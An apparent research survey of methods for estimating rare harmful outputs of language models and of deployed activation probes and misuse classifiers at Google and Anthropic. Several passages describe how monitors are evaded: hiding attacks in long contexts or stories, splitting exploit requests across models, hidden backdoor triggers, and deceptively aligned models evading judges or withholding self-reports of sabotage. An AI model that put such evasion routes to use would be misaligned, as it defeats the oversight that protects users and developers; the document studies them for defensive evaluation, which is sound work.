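Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and sent each one 10,000 times, without jailbreaks, to five safety-trained open models. A small language model trained as a judge scored every answer from 0 to 1, and answers that scored at least 0.75 counted as harmful. For comparison, they collected one "greedy" answer per request, in which the model always picks the most probable token.

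| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the count rose from 5 requests to about 232. Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

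The judge's mistakes could inflate these figures. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one of 10,000 answers to about 63% of requests, even for a perfectly safe model. False alarms are unlikely to explain most of the increase, given the Olmo result. For 82% of the requests, the same judge flagged none of Olmo's 10,000 answers, so its false alarm rate on Olmo's answers can't be much above one in 50,000. The rate could be higher on Llama's answers, but it would have to be many times higher to account for 74%.

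### Sampling from a less cautious copy

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is too expensive for routine testing. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, with answers in place of Wu and Hilton's prompts. They alter the model's activations as it writes, so that it refuses less often, and they can adjust the strength of this change. Because the original model $p$ and the altered model $q$ both write one token at a time, the weight of an answer $y$ is a product of ratios:

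$$w(y) = \prod_t \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{q(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}.$$

The estimate of $Q(x)$ is the sum of the weights of the harmful answers, divided by the total number of answers. Suppose the altered model gives three answers of three tokens each:

| Answer | Probability under the original model | Probability under the altered model | Weight | Added to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
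| A, harmful | 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0001 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| B, a refusal | 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72 | 0.3 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.18 | 4 | 0 |
| C, harmful | 0.0001 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.000012 | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

The estimate is 0.0012/3, or 4 in 10,000. Direct sampling would need 2,500 answers on average to produce a single harmful one.

This works badly if some harmful answer is more likely under the original model than under the altered one. If answer C had a weight of 3, the estimate would jump to about 1. Angell and colleagues limit such weights in two ways. They can sample each token from a weighted average of the two models' probabilities. With equal shares, no token's ratio can exceed 2. They can also switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, which makes all later ratios equal 1. With equal shares and a switch after five tokens,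 no answer can have a weight above $2^5 = 32$.

A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers, but those answers are less like the ones the original model would give. Angell and colleagues try many combinations of strength, mixing share and switching point on a tenth of the requests, then use the best combination for every request.

### Where direct sampling can confirm the estimates

The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$, where 500 direct samples would usually contain no harmful answer. The method also worked on flattering the user and inventing facts, two faults that refusals would not prevent. They tested each fault with 20 innocent-looking prompts, and the method's advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer fault.

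The evidence is weakest at the bottom of this range, because the reference values come from only 10,000 direct samples. If 10 of those samples are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. If only one is harmful, the interval runs from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The comparison also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers. A request with a true rate of one in 100,000 would therefore enter the comparison only by luck, and its reference value would be at least ten times too high.

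Liu and colleagues independently tested Angell and colleagues' method on Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 samples per run. Averaged over five runs, its estimates were off by 31% for a disinformation prompt, 44% for a harassment prompt and 129% for a prompt about illegal goods. These errors may reflect poor settings more than a flaw in the method, because the altered model, which is meant to produce harmful answers more often than the original, produced them less often on the first two prompts. The test was also a poor one for any rare-event method, because the events were fairly common, with reference rates between 0.25% and 3.8%. Plain sampling with the same budget would have had standard errors of roughly 9%, 7% and 28%.

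### A request in other words

Angell and colleagues used the less compute-intensive estimates to study how a request's wording affects the probability of a harmful answer. They had another language model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. The paraphrases were not designed as attacks and generally kept the meaning, yet they often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst paraphrase.

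Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect of wording, but direct sampling can check it. For each of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen. Wording therefore has a real and large effect, and an accurate estimate for one prompt can be a poor guide to the risk from the same request worded differently.

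The very low estimates deserve less trust. For another request, the method put Phi-4's risk at 5 in a trillion, far too low to confirm by direct sampling. An estimate that small means that every harmful answer sampled from the altered model was extremely unlikely under the original model. The original might still give some other harmful answer much more often, if that answer never appeared in the sample.

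### Following a trend back to the original model

Pernice and Aranguri also use a less cautious variant of the model, but they replace reweighting with extrapolation. They blend the two models' logits:

$$\ell_\alpha = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{variant}}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the blend is the variant, which seldom refuses, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the original. They measure how often the blended models comply with a harmful request and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that rate against $\alpha$, using only blends that comply less than half the time. Extending the line to $\alpha = 1$ gives the estimate for the original. For example, if the rate is 40% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 4% at $\alpha = 0.7$, it falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in $\alpha$, so the estimate is about 0.13%.

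Pernice and Aranguri tested their method on Qwen 3 4B with 200 harmful prompts and 100,000 direct samples per prompt. They kept the prompts on which the model never complied in 100 attempts and tried to predict which would produce at least one harmful answer in 100,000. The method matched the AUROC of direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer samples.

AUROC depends only on ranking, so the result does not establish that the probabilities are accurate. It would be the same if every estimate were 50 times too low. Estimating a rate of one in 100,000 also requires a long extrapolation. With 100 answers per blend, the lowest measurable nonzero rate is 1%, so the line must extend across three more orders of magnitude. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

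They report that their method also beat importance sampling, but the importance sampling they tested drew every answer from the unmoderated variant. It lacked the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights, so the comparison doesn't show that extrapolation beats their version. The 30-fold saving is useful for deciding which prompts need more testing, and a developer who needs a probability could then apply a reweighting method to those prompts.

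### Searching with the original model

Liu and colleagues reach rare answers while drawing every token from the original model. They start many answers at once and pause them at intervals to sort the unfinished texts into groups, first by the model's activations and later by a harm score. They then copy texts in groups that have few and remove some from crowded groups. The copies share the weight of the texts they replace. If a text with a weight of 0.001 becomes ten copies, each has a weight of 0.0001, so the total probability stays the same. The estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers at the end.

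The estimate is right on average however the texts are grouped, but a poor grouping makes individual runs unreliable. Liu and colleagues estimated how often a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories produces toxic ones, for which the reference probability was $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$. Over 40 runs with their best groupings, the average estimate was within 5% of this value, but estimates from single runs varied by more than the probability. The method needed about half as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision. Grouping texts by the harm score alone did worse than direct sampling, because a story's first words rarely show whether it will turn toxic.

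Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow a technique from statistical physics. They cut a finished text at some point and let the model write a new ending. An acceptance rule favours endings that score higher on some measure, and they strengthen this preference in steps. They then combine the texts from all the steps, correcting for the preference, to recover the model's true distribution of scores.

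Dorman and colleagues tried this on a children's story model with 8 million parameters. They measured the reading age of its stories, which a formula calculates from word and sentence length, and used a high reading age as a harmless stand-in for unwanted behaviour. With about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million direct samples, the method covered scores that direct sampling never reached, at probability densities orders of magnitude lower. In the far tail, however, doubling the length of the search changed some estimates by almost as much as the estimates themselves. They conclude that these estimates are probably right only to within an order of magnitude.

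The search needs a score that rises gradually as a text gets closer to the event. For a property that is almost always absent, such as a dangerous instruction, researchers have to build a measure of how close a text comes to having it.

### Checks down to one in a billion

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) checked estimates at the lowest probabilities so far. They tested their method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could estimate independently, some as low as $10^{-9}$, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a Gemma 2 model (about 2.6 billion).

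Their method is importance sampling from a copy of the model with changed weights. They can't train the copy directly on the event when the event never appears in its samples, so they train it on a related signal that they can measure in any text. Suppose the event is that an AI agent gains elevated permissions and then deletes important data. The signal could be the probability that the agent issues a delete command. This includes harmless attempts without the permissions, but those only waste samples, because they count as zero when the exact definition of the event is applied later. Omitting some ways of deleting the data from the signal would be worse, because the copy would then undersample them. They also add a penalty to keep the copy from concentrating on the few versions of the event that are easiest to produce.

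For events with probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$ that depend on particular tokens appearing, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. On GPT-2, for events with probabilities below $10^{-7}$, 95% of repeated estimates using 128 samples each fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average. This margin is wide, but it would distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion. Yang and colleagues also ran Dorman and colleagues' method on some of their events, and it found no examples of events with probabilities below about $10^{-5}$.

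These results come from small models and precisely defined events. A developer wanting to estimate the chance of subtle sabotage would first have to find a signal that covers every form of it.

### Models behind an API

All the methods described so far need access to the model's weights, its token probabilities or its partly written answers. Outside auditors can often only send prompts and read replies through an API. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RARETRAP, a method for this situation. Unlike the others, it estimates risk over a distribution of prompts.

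RARETRAP draws 200 random numbers from normal distributions and converts them into a 40-token prompt using the token embeddings of a separate small model. This defines an exact distribution of prompts, but they don't resemble what users type. The method then approaches the rare event in stages, as Parulekar and Liu do with activations. It sends 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 that produce the most extreme replies, and makes small random changes to their numbers to create 900 more prompts whose replies are at least as extreme. Each completed stage multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1.

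In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to produce a reply of at least 6,000 tokens. The longest tenth of its first 1,000 replies had at least 492 tokens. The next two thresholds were 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and 23.3% of the final group reached 6,000. The estimate is therefore

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.233 = 2.33 \times 10^{-4},$$

from 3,700 queries. With more reasoning effort, the probability of at least 20,000 tokens was $3.35 \times 10^{-4}$. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting it was about 1.3%, and in nearly every such case hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance and the user received no visible text.

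Eshra and colleagues also tested ten open models for overlong replies and extreme repetition. A program can count tokens and repeated phrases, so these results don't depend on a judge. Overlong replies waste money and computing power, but they are weak evidence of whether a model will help someone do harm. Applying the method to harmful answers would require a severity score that rises gradually, because a judge that gives every refusal a zero would provide no direction for the search.

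The estimates depend heavily on the distribution of prompts. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the probability of an overlong reply was 54.5% with prompts shaped by the model's own vocabulary and 0.93% with prompts shaped by a small Qwen model's vocabulary. Doubling or halving the number of random inputs also changed some results severalfold. This is *failure 6, the wrong distribution*, and Eshra and colleagues acknowledge it. They present the numbers as a common standard for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour. They compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four cases, found close agreement, and claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those cases cover.

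### When the judge is wrong

For harmful answers, most methods estimate how often a judge will flag the model, which is not the same as how often the model does harm. Let $p$ be the true rate of harmful answers, $s$ the share of them that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The rate that the methods estimate is

$$sp + f(1-p).$$

Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful, and the judge catches 90% of these but also flags one harmless answer in 1,000. The flagged rate is then about 1.09 in 1,000, nearly 11 times the true rate. Taking more samples makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. A developer could measure the false-alarm rate $f$ and subtract it, but the uncertainty in $f$ would have to be much smaller than the true rate $p$. To show with 95% confidence that $f$ is below one in 100,000, people would have to check about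 300,000 harmless answers without finding a false alarm.

Reweighting makes the judge's individual mistakes easier to notice. In the example with three answers, the refusal had a weight of 4 because the original model refuses more readily than the altered one. If the judge had flagged it by mistake, the estimate would have been about 1.33, which is impossible for a probability. Among 500 samples, one such mistake would add 0.008, or 80 times a true rate of $10^{-4}$. A few flagged answers with large weights will often account for most of an estimate, so a person can read them to check for mistakes.

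Missed harm is harder to notice. If the judge never recognises some kind of harmful answer, that kind adds nothing to the estimate, whatever its weight (*failure 5, the blind detector*). Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harm that evades the judge. Agreement with direct sampling doesn't show that the judge catches such harm, because the same judge scores both sets of answers.

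Dorman and colleagues' story model shows how a search can exploit a crude measure. Some of the stories with the highest reading age contained invented names that repeated one syllable dozens of times. The reading-age formula treats such a name as a very long word, so it scores the nonsense as difficult prose. The estimate may be correct as the probability of a high score, but it isn't the probability that the model writes like an academic.

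Developers may also revise their definition of harm after collecting the samples. Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the threshold for a toxic story, which raised the reference probability from $4.4 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$. When they reused the old samples, the method of Angell and colleagues gave an estimate 58% too low because its sampling had focused on the original definition. The method of Liu and colleagues stayed within about 2% with its best groupings. A developer who expects to change the definition should therefore keep some samples from the original model or choose a new altered model after each change.

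### Access, range and evidence

The table compares the methods by what they require and how far researchers have checked them. The last column matters because researchers can read an actual failure and use it in training, which they can't do with an extrapolated rate.

| Method | Access needed | Lowest probability checked | How it recognises the event | Produces failures of the original model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
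| Angell and colleagues | Weights | About $10^{-4}$, weakly at that level | Language-model judge | Yes, with their probabilities |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Logits of the model and a less cautious variant | About $10^{-5}$, for ranking prompts only | Language-model judge | No, it infers the rate from blended models |
| Liu and colleagues | Activations, and control over partly written answers | About $10^{-5}$ on a small model, $2.5 \times 10^{-3}$ on Llama 3.1 8B | Trained classifier or judge | Yes |
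| Dorman and colleagues | Ability to restart an answer partway | About $10^{-6}$ on a very small model | Formula | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | Weights, and training of a copy | $10^{-9}$ on small models | Exact definition | Yes, with their probabilities |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts and replies only | Range of four direct comparisons; lowest estimate about $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | Token count or repetition formula | Yes, with the prompts that cause them |

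For harmful answers from models with several billion parameters, the evidence only covers probabilities down to about one in 10,000. At that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day could have 100 failures daily. ARC's example of $10^{-18}$ is 14 orders of magnitude lower. Yang and colleagues have covered part of the range in between, but only for events that a program can recognise exactly.

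These methods all infer something about unseen answers from sampled ones, which ARC's rule for mechanistic estimates forbids. They don't require a formal explanation of the network, so developers can use this kind of tail-risk estimation even if ARC's search for explanations fails.

### Failures that no proposal reaches

In importance sampling, the distribution that supplies the samples is called the proposal. Yang and colleagues express the trade-off that Hilton described, between focusing on the event and covering all its versions, in a formula for the relative error of an estimate from $N$ samples:

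$$\left(\frac{\text{standard error}}{\mu}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

The true probability is $\mu$, $r$ is the share of the proposal's samples in which the event occurs, and $\chi^2$ measures how much the proposal's mix of failures differs from the original model's. If half the samples are failures and the mixes match, 1,000 samples give an error of about 3%.

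Now suppose that 90% of the original model's failures are of a kind that makes up only one in 10,000 of the proposal's failures. Then $\chi^2$ is about 8,100 and the error is about 400%. The developer would probably not notice, because in about 95% of runs none of the roughly 500 sampled failures is of that kind. In those runs, all the weights look stable and the estimate is ten times too low. In most of the remaining runs, one such failure appears with an enormous weight and the estimate is about 18 times too high. The average over all runs is correct, but a developer usually has only one run. Yang and colleagues point out that a developer cannot tell from the weights of observed failures whether the proposal covers the unobserved ones.

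Mixing in the original model prevents infinite weights but doesn't solve this problem. If the altered model makes none of a failure's tokens more likely than the original does, the mixture will produce that failure no more often than the original, so finding it will be at least as hard as with direct sampling.

The other methods have similar gaps. A less cautious variant exposes answers that refusal training had suppressed, but a model that secretly puts a flaw in someone's code is not refusing anything, so its rate of sabotage might be the same in all of Pernice and Aranguri's blends and too low to observe in any of them. Liu and colleagues' method needs some sign of the failure in the unfinished text or its activations, and the searches of Dorman and Eshra need scores that rise before the failure occurs. Without these early signs, both approaches do little better than direct sampling.

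A hidden trigger defeats all of them more simply. If a model misbehaves only after a secret phrase, its true risk on a prompt without that phrase may be close to zero, so even a perfect estimate of $Q(x)$ would not reveal the misbehavior. RARETRAP varies the prompts, but its random 40-token strings would almost never contain a long, deliberately chosen phrase, and replies to nearby prompts would contain no sign of it.

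Developers can reduce these gaps by using several different proposals and comparing the failures each finds. They can also plant failures of known frequency in a test copy of the model and check whether a proposal reaches them, though planted failures may be easier to reach than natural ones. Estimating the probability of a failure that no proposal reaches would require an estimator that works from the structure of the network, as ARC intends. Nobody has yet built one that works for whole answers.

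## Monitoring internal activations in deployed systems

Google and Anthropic already run probes on the activations of language models in public use. Real traffic is a harder test than the laboratory experiments because a popular model may receive millions of requests a day, almost all harmless. Both companies use the probes to detect misuse, such as a user seeking help with a cyberattack, whereas ARC mainly wanted to catch misbehaviour by the model itself.

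### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Having a second language model about as capable as Gemini read every request might double the cost of the service. A probe reuses activations that Gemini computes anyway, and the best probes made about as few errors as a language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google drew on the results when it added probes to public versions of Gemini.

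The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts only. They then tested them on very long ones, in which whole code repositories, often more than 900,000 tokens in total, surround the request. This table gives some of the error rates:

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed attacks spread over several turns |
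|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose each token of an attack scores 9 and every other token scores −1. In a 200-token prompt with 100 attack tokens, the average is 4 and the probe raises an alarm. In a 900,000-token prompt with the same 100 attack tokens, the average is about −0.999. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but so many ordinary tokens can still outweigh the attack tokens.

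The rolling-window probe computes a weighted average for every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest. This cut the miss rate on long attacks to 3% without any long training examples. Training on long prompts also worked, but was 22 times as expensive. Taking the highest score can cause more false alarms on long prompts, because they give a probe many more chances to be wrong. If a harmless prompt had 900,000 stretches, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, it would have about a 59% chance of setting one off. Another probe that Kramár and colleagues tried missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

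Some weaknesses are unrelated to length. When the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro hide each attack inside a story, the rolling-window probe missed 42% of the attacks and Flash missed 21%. This is partly because the researchers set the thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for detecting jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe monitors every exchange while Claude is writing. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the request and the answer together. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the second model at 45%.

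The probe scores an answer token by token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may open with the same harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe towards predicting a 50% chance of harm there. Anthropic therefore gives most weight in training to the tokens the probe scores as most likely harmful, so a low score on a harmless opening adds little to the training loss. It also averages the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token doesn't raise an alarm.

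The probe takes very little computation to run. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, whereas the first generation of classifiers, which had no probe, added 23.7%.

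For a month from 1 December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The first generation had refused 0.38% of harmless queries, but a later version of that design had already reduced this to 0.073%. Two intermediate systems without probes had slightly lower refusal rates than the final one, so the probe mainly reduced the cost of running the system.

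The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts over roughly 1,700 hours and found one serious jailbreak, defined as one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. With the previous generation, they had found 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce one or none about 12% of the time, so luck could explain the difference.

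Anthropic has since extended the design to cyberattacks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June, describes a probe that screens all traffic and a language model that helps decide what to block. On most interfaces, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead. In a test where Fable had to build working attacks on a browser engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so a real attacker would have received a fair amount of help first.

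The September release, Claude Fable 5.1, has the same two stages. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, outside testers spent about 74 hours trying to get exploits for known vulnerabilities and never got a complete one from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions they split a task into requests that looked defensive or educational, and in four of those they got an exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. A detector that scores one request at a time could not be expected to stop this, because each request was acceptable by itself.

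OpenAI has also studied activation monitoring. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) compares ways to improve on a simple probe trained on labelled data. But the monitors OpenAI is known to use seem to work on text. Cunningham and colleagues quote its description of a fast first-stage model that determines whether content is related to biology. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (IT Brief UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to review its own coding agents' written reasoning and tool use after each session.

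### Known harms and unknown ones

All the deployed probes are supervised, meaning they learned from examples that people or other models had labelled as harmful or harmless. Anthropic trains its cyber classifiers to separate four categories of use, from prohibited to benign, and publishes long lists of what belongs in each. None of these systems is an anomaly detector in ARC's sense, because an anomaly detector would learn only from trusted examples and would need no such list.

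The two kinds of detector respond to different changes in the activations. A linear probe scores a list of activations $x$ as $w \cdot x + b$, where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are fixed in training. If a new kind of behaviour shifts the activations by $v$, the score changes by $w \cdot v$, which is zero when $v$ is at right angles to $w$, however large the shift. A measure of distance from normal activations would rise for a shift in any direction that is rare in normal traffic. It could therefore catch a harm that nobody had thought of, but it would also respond to harmless novelty, such as a rare programming language or an unusually long document.

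An anomaly detector would also miss much of what the deployed probes catch. A model may use the same mechanism to explain how to make a dangerous chemical as it does for a safe one, so a request for harmful information need not cause anything abnormal inside the model. An anomaly detector is better suited to finding a hidden backdoor or a model that has started to sabotage its work. Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe falls between the deployed probes and anomaly detectors, because it needed a well-chosen question but no examples of sabotage.

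Supervised detectors improve after someone discovers a harm. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that in July 2026 Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that blocks one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. By then, the technique had already led the US government to impose export controls. An anomaly detector would be most useful earlier, when it could flag the first few uses of a technique so that developers could label them and train a probe.

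A company could probably build a trusted set for such a detector from its own traffic. If only one request in a million is harmful, a random sample will be almost entirely clean, unlike the contaminated sets that weakened Keenan and colleagues' detector. But this works only for rare faults. If a model put subtle flaws into 5% of its code, the sample would be contaminated too.

### Nine real alarms among 10,000

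When harmful requests are rare, any kind of detector can have low error rates and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, 10 of them harmful. A detector that catches 90% of the harmful requests and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones raises 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false alarms a day.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, the detector catches a share $d$ of those, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then the proportion of alarms that are real is

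$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

In this example, 9 out of 10,009 alarms are real, or about 0.09%. Catching all 10 harmful requests would raise the proportion only to 0.1%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million. The rolling-window probe's false-positive rate of 0.7% on ordinary short prompts would produce about 70,000 false alarms a day.

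How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm triggers. If it only hands the request to a weaker model, 10,000 false alarms mean a slightly worse answer for one request in a thousand. Anthropic accepts far more than that for Fable 5, whose cyber classifiers deliberately block many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early company data showing that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to another model, so up to one session in twenty may have included a switch. Even when the response is automatic, false alarms can be too frequent. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives.

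False alarms are a much bigger problem if a person has to read each flagged exchange. At five minutes per alarm, 10,000 alarms take about 830 hours, a day's work for more than 100 people. Reviewers who see almost nothing but false alarms may also start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, although those flags concerned flawed training environments, not users' requests.

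### A cheap stage before a costly one

A chain of detectors can reduce computation and false alarms. Suppose a probe catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly escalates 5.5% of harmless ones, roughly the share that Anthropic's probe escalated. A slower, more accurate classifier then processes about 550,000 requests a day instead of 10 million. If it catches 95% of the harmful requests that reach it and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, the chain raises 9 true alarms and about 550 false ones a day. One alarm in 62 is then real, up from one in 1,100, and half a dozen reviewers could check them all.

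This calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. But a probe escalates harmless requests that look suspicious, and the second classifier is more likely to be wrong about those too. In the worst case, every harmless request that the classifier would flag is among those escalated, so the chain still raises 10,000 false alarms and only saves computing power. Anthropic's trial suggests that the real effect is between these two extremes. Its system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or about 0.9% of what the probe had escalated. If nearly all of those flags were false, a service with 10 million requests a day would have about 5,000 false alarms a day.

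It therefore helps if the stages rely on different information. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more jailbreaks than combining two classifiers. This supports ARC's assumption that activations contain useful evidence that a reader of the text may miss. Johnston and colleagues found that activation-based anomaly detectors tend to fail on the same tasks, so two of them would make a poor chain.

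In a chain, the second stage checks only what the probe flags, so any harmful requests the probe misses get through. Developers therefore set the probe's threshold low and accept many false escalations. Google's researchers tested using the probe's verdict when its score was very high or very low and sending the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone and used Flash on only 8% of prompts, though the error bars were wide.

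The savings from these chains are well established, but it is less certain how well the chains resist a determined attacker. A 2025 study by Anthropic found that a cheap first stage cut the cost of monitoring more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance. The red-teamers in that study did not know about the detectors, so they were not trying to evade them. Optimising a model against any detector can also weaken that detector.

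### What an anomaly score would have to achieve

An unsupervised anomaly score could run beside the supervised probe and send its own selection of requests to the second stage. If it wrongly escalated 1% of harmless requests, about 100,000 a day, it would add nearly a fifth to the second stage's workload, assuming the probe already escalates 5.5%. If a new kind of harm that the probe doesn't recognise occurred 10 times a day, a random sample of 100,000 requests would contain one case about every ten days.

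If the score matched the best results on quirky Mistral models from detectors that used only trusted data, it would catch roughly a fifth of the harmful requests by the earlier estimate, or two a day. If the second stage detects 90% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, reviewers would see about 100 extra false alarms a day and one or two real ones. That is a better ratio of real to false alarms than the single detector achieved with a 90% detection rate. A laboratory score that would be hopeless as the only alarm could therefore still be useful for selecting cases for closer inspection.

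The calculation depends on two generous assumptions. One is that the second stage can recognise a harm that nobody has described to it. A classifier trained on the same examples as the probe might dismiss every case the anomaly score flagged, so this stage would have to be a person or a general language model with a broad instruction. The other is that the score works as well on real traffic as it did in the laboratory, where the trusted and test questions came from the same few tasks. If harmless but unfamiliar requests raised the false-positive rate to 10%, the second stage would have to read a million extra requests a day, bringing its total workload to nearly three times the previous level.

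Self-assessment, a newer method, already does part of this job. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced it in October. Claude answers a short question about the safety of each conversation right after it responds. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, so they leave out any harmful conversations it missed. But Anthropic also reports that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that the company's other methods had not identified. Anomaly scores are also meant to find harms that other detectors miss, but self-assessment gives a one-sentence reason for each flag, which a distance in activation space does not.

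Self-assessment relies on the model to report honestly, so a deceptively aligned model could fail to report its own sabotage. An anomaly score would not need the model's cooperation, so the best place to try one may be in monitoring AI agents inside a company, where the concern is the model's own conduct and current monitors mostly read text. With 10,000 agent sessions a day, a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 100 false alarms, which a small team could review without a second screening stage.

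A company could test this without knowing in advance which sessions are bad. It would run the score for some weeks without acting on it, then select the highest-scoring sessions that its existing monitors had passed and mix them with an equal number of random sessions that had also passed. Reviewers would check them all without knowing which were which. If they found more real problems among the high-scoring sessions, the score would be helping to find problems that the existing monitors miss. If they found none in either group, the score might have failed or there might have been nothing to find, and the company could plant known faults to find out which.

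## Estimating rare failures before a model is released

Monitors act on failures that have already begun. Before a release, a developer must judge from a limited number of test runs how a model will behave over perhaps billions of real requests.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials. The chance of seeing no failure at all is $(1-p)^n$, and this falls to 5% when

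$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A model with a failure rate above $3/n$ would fail at least once in more than 95% of tests of $n$ trials, so $3/n$ is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures. With 10,000 failure-free trials, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. A developer would need three billion failure-free trials to lower that figure to one.

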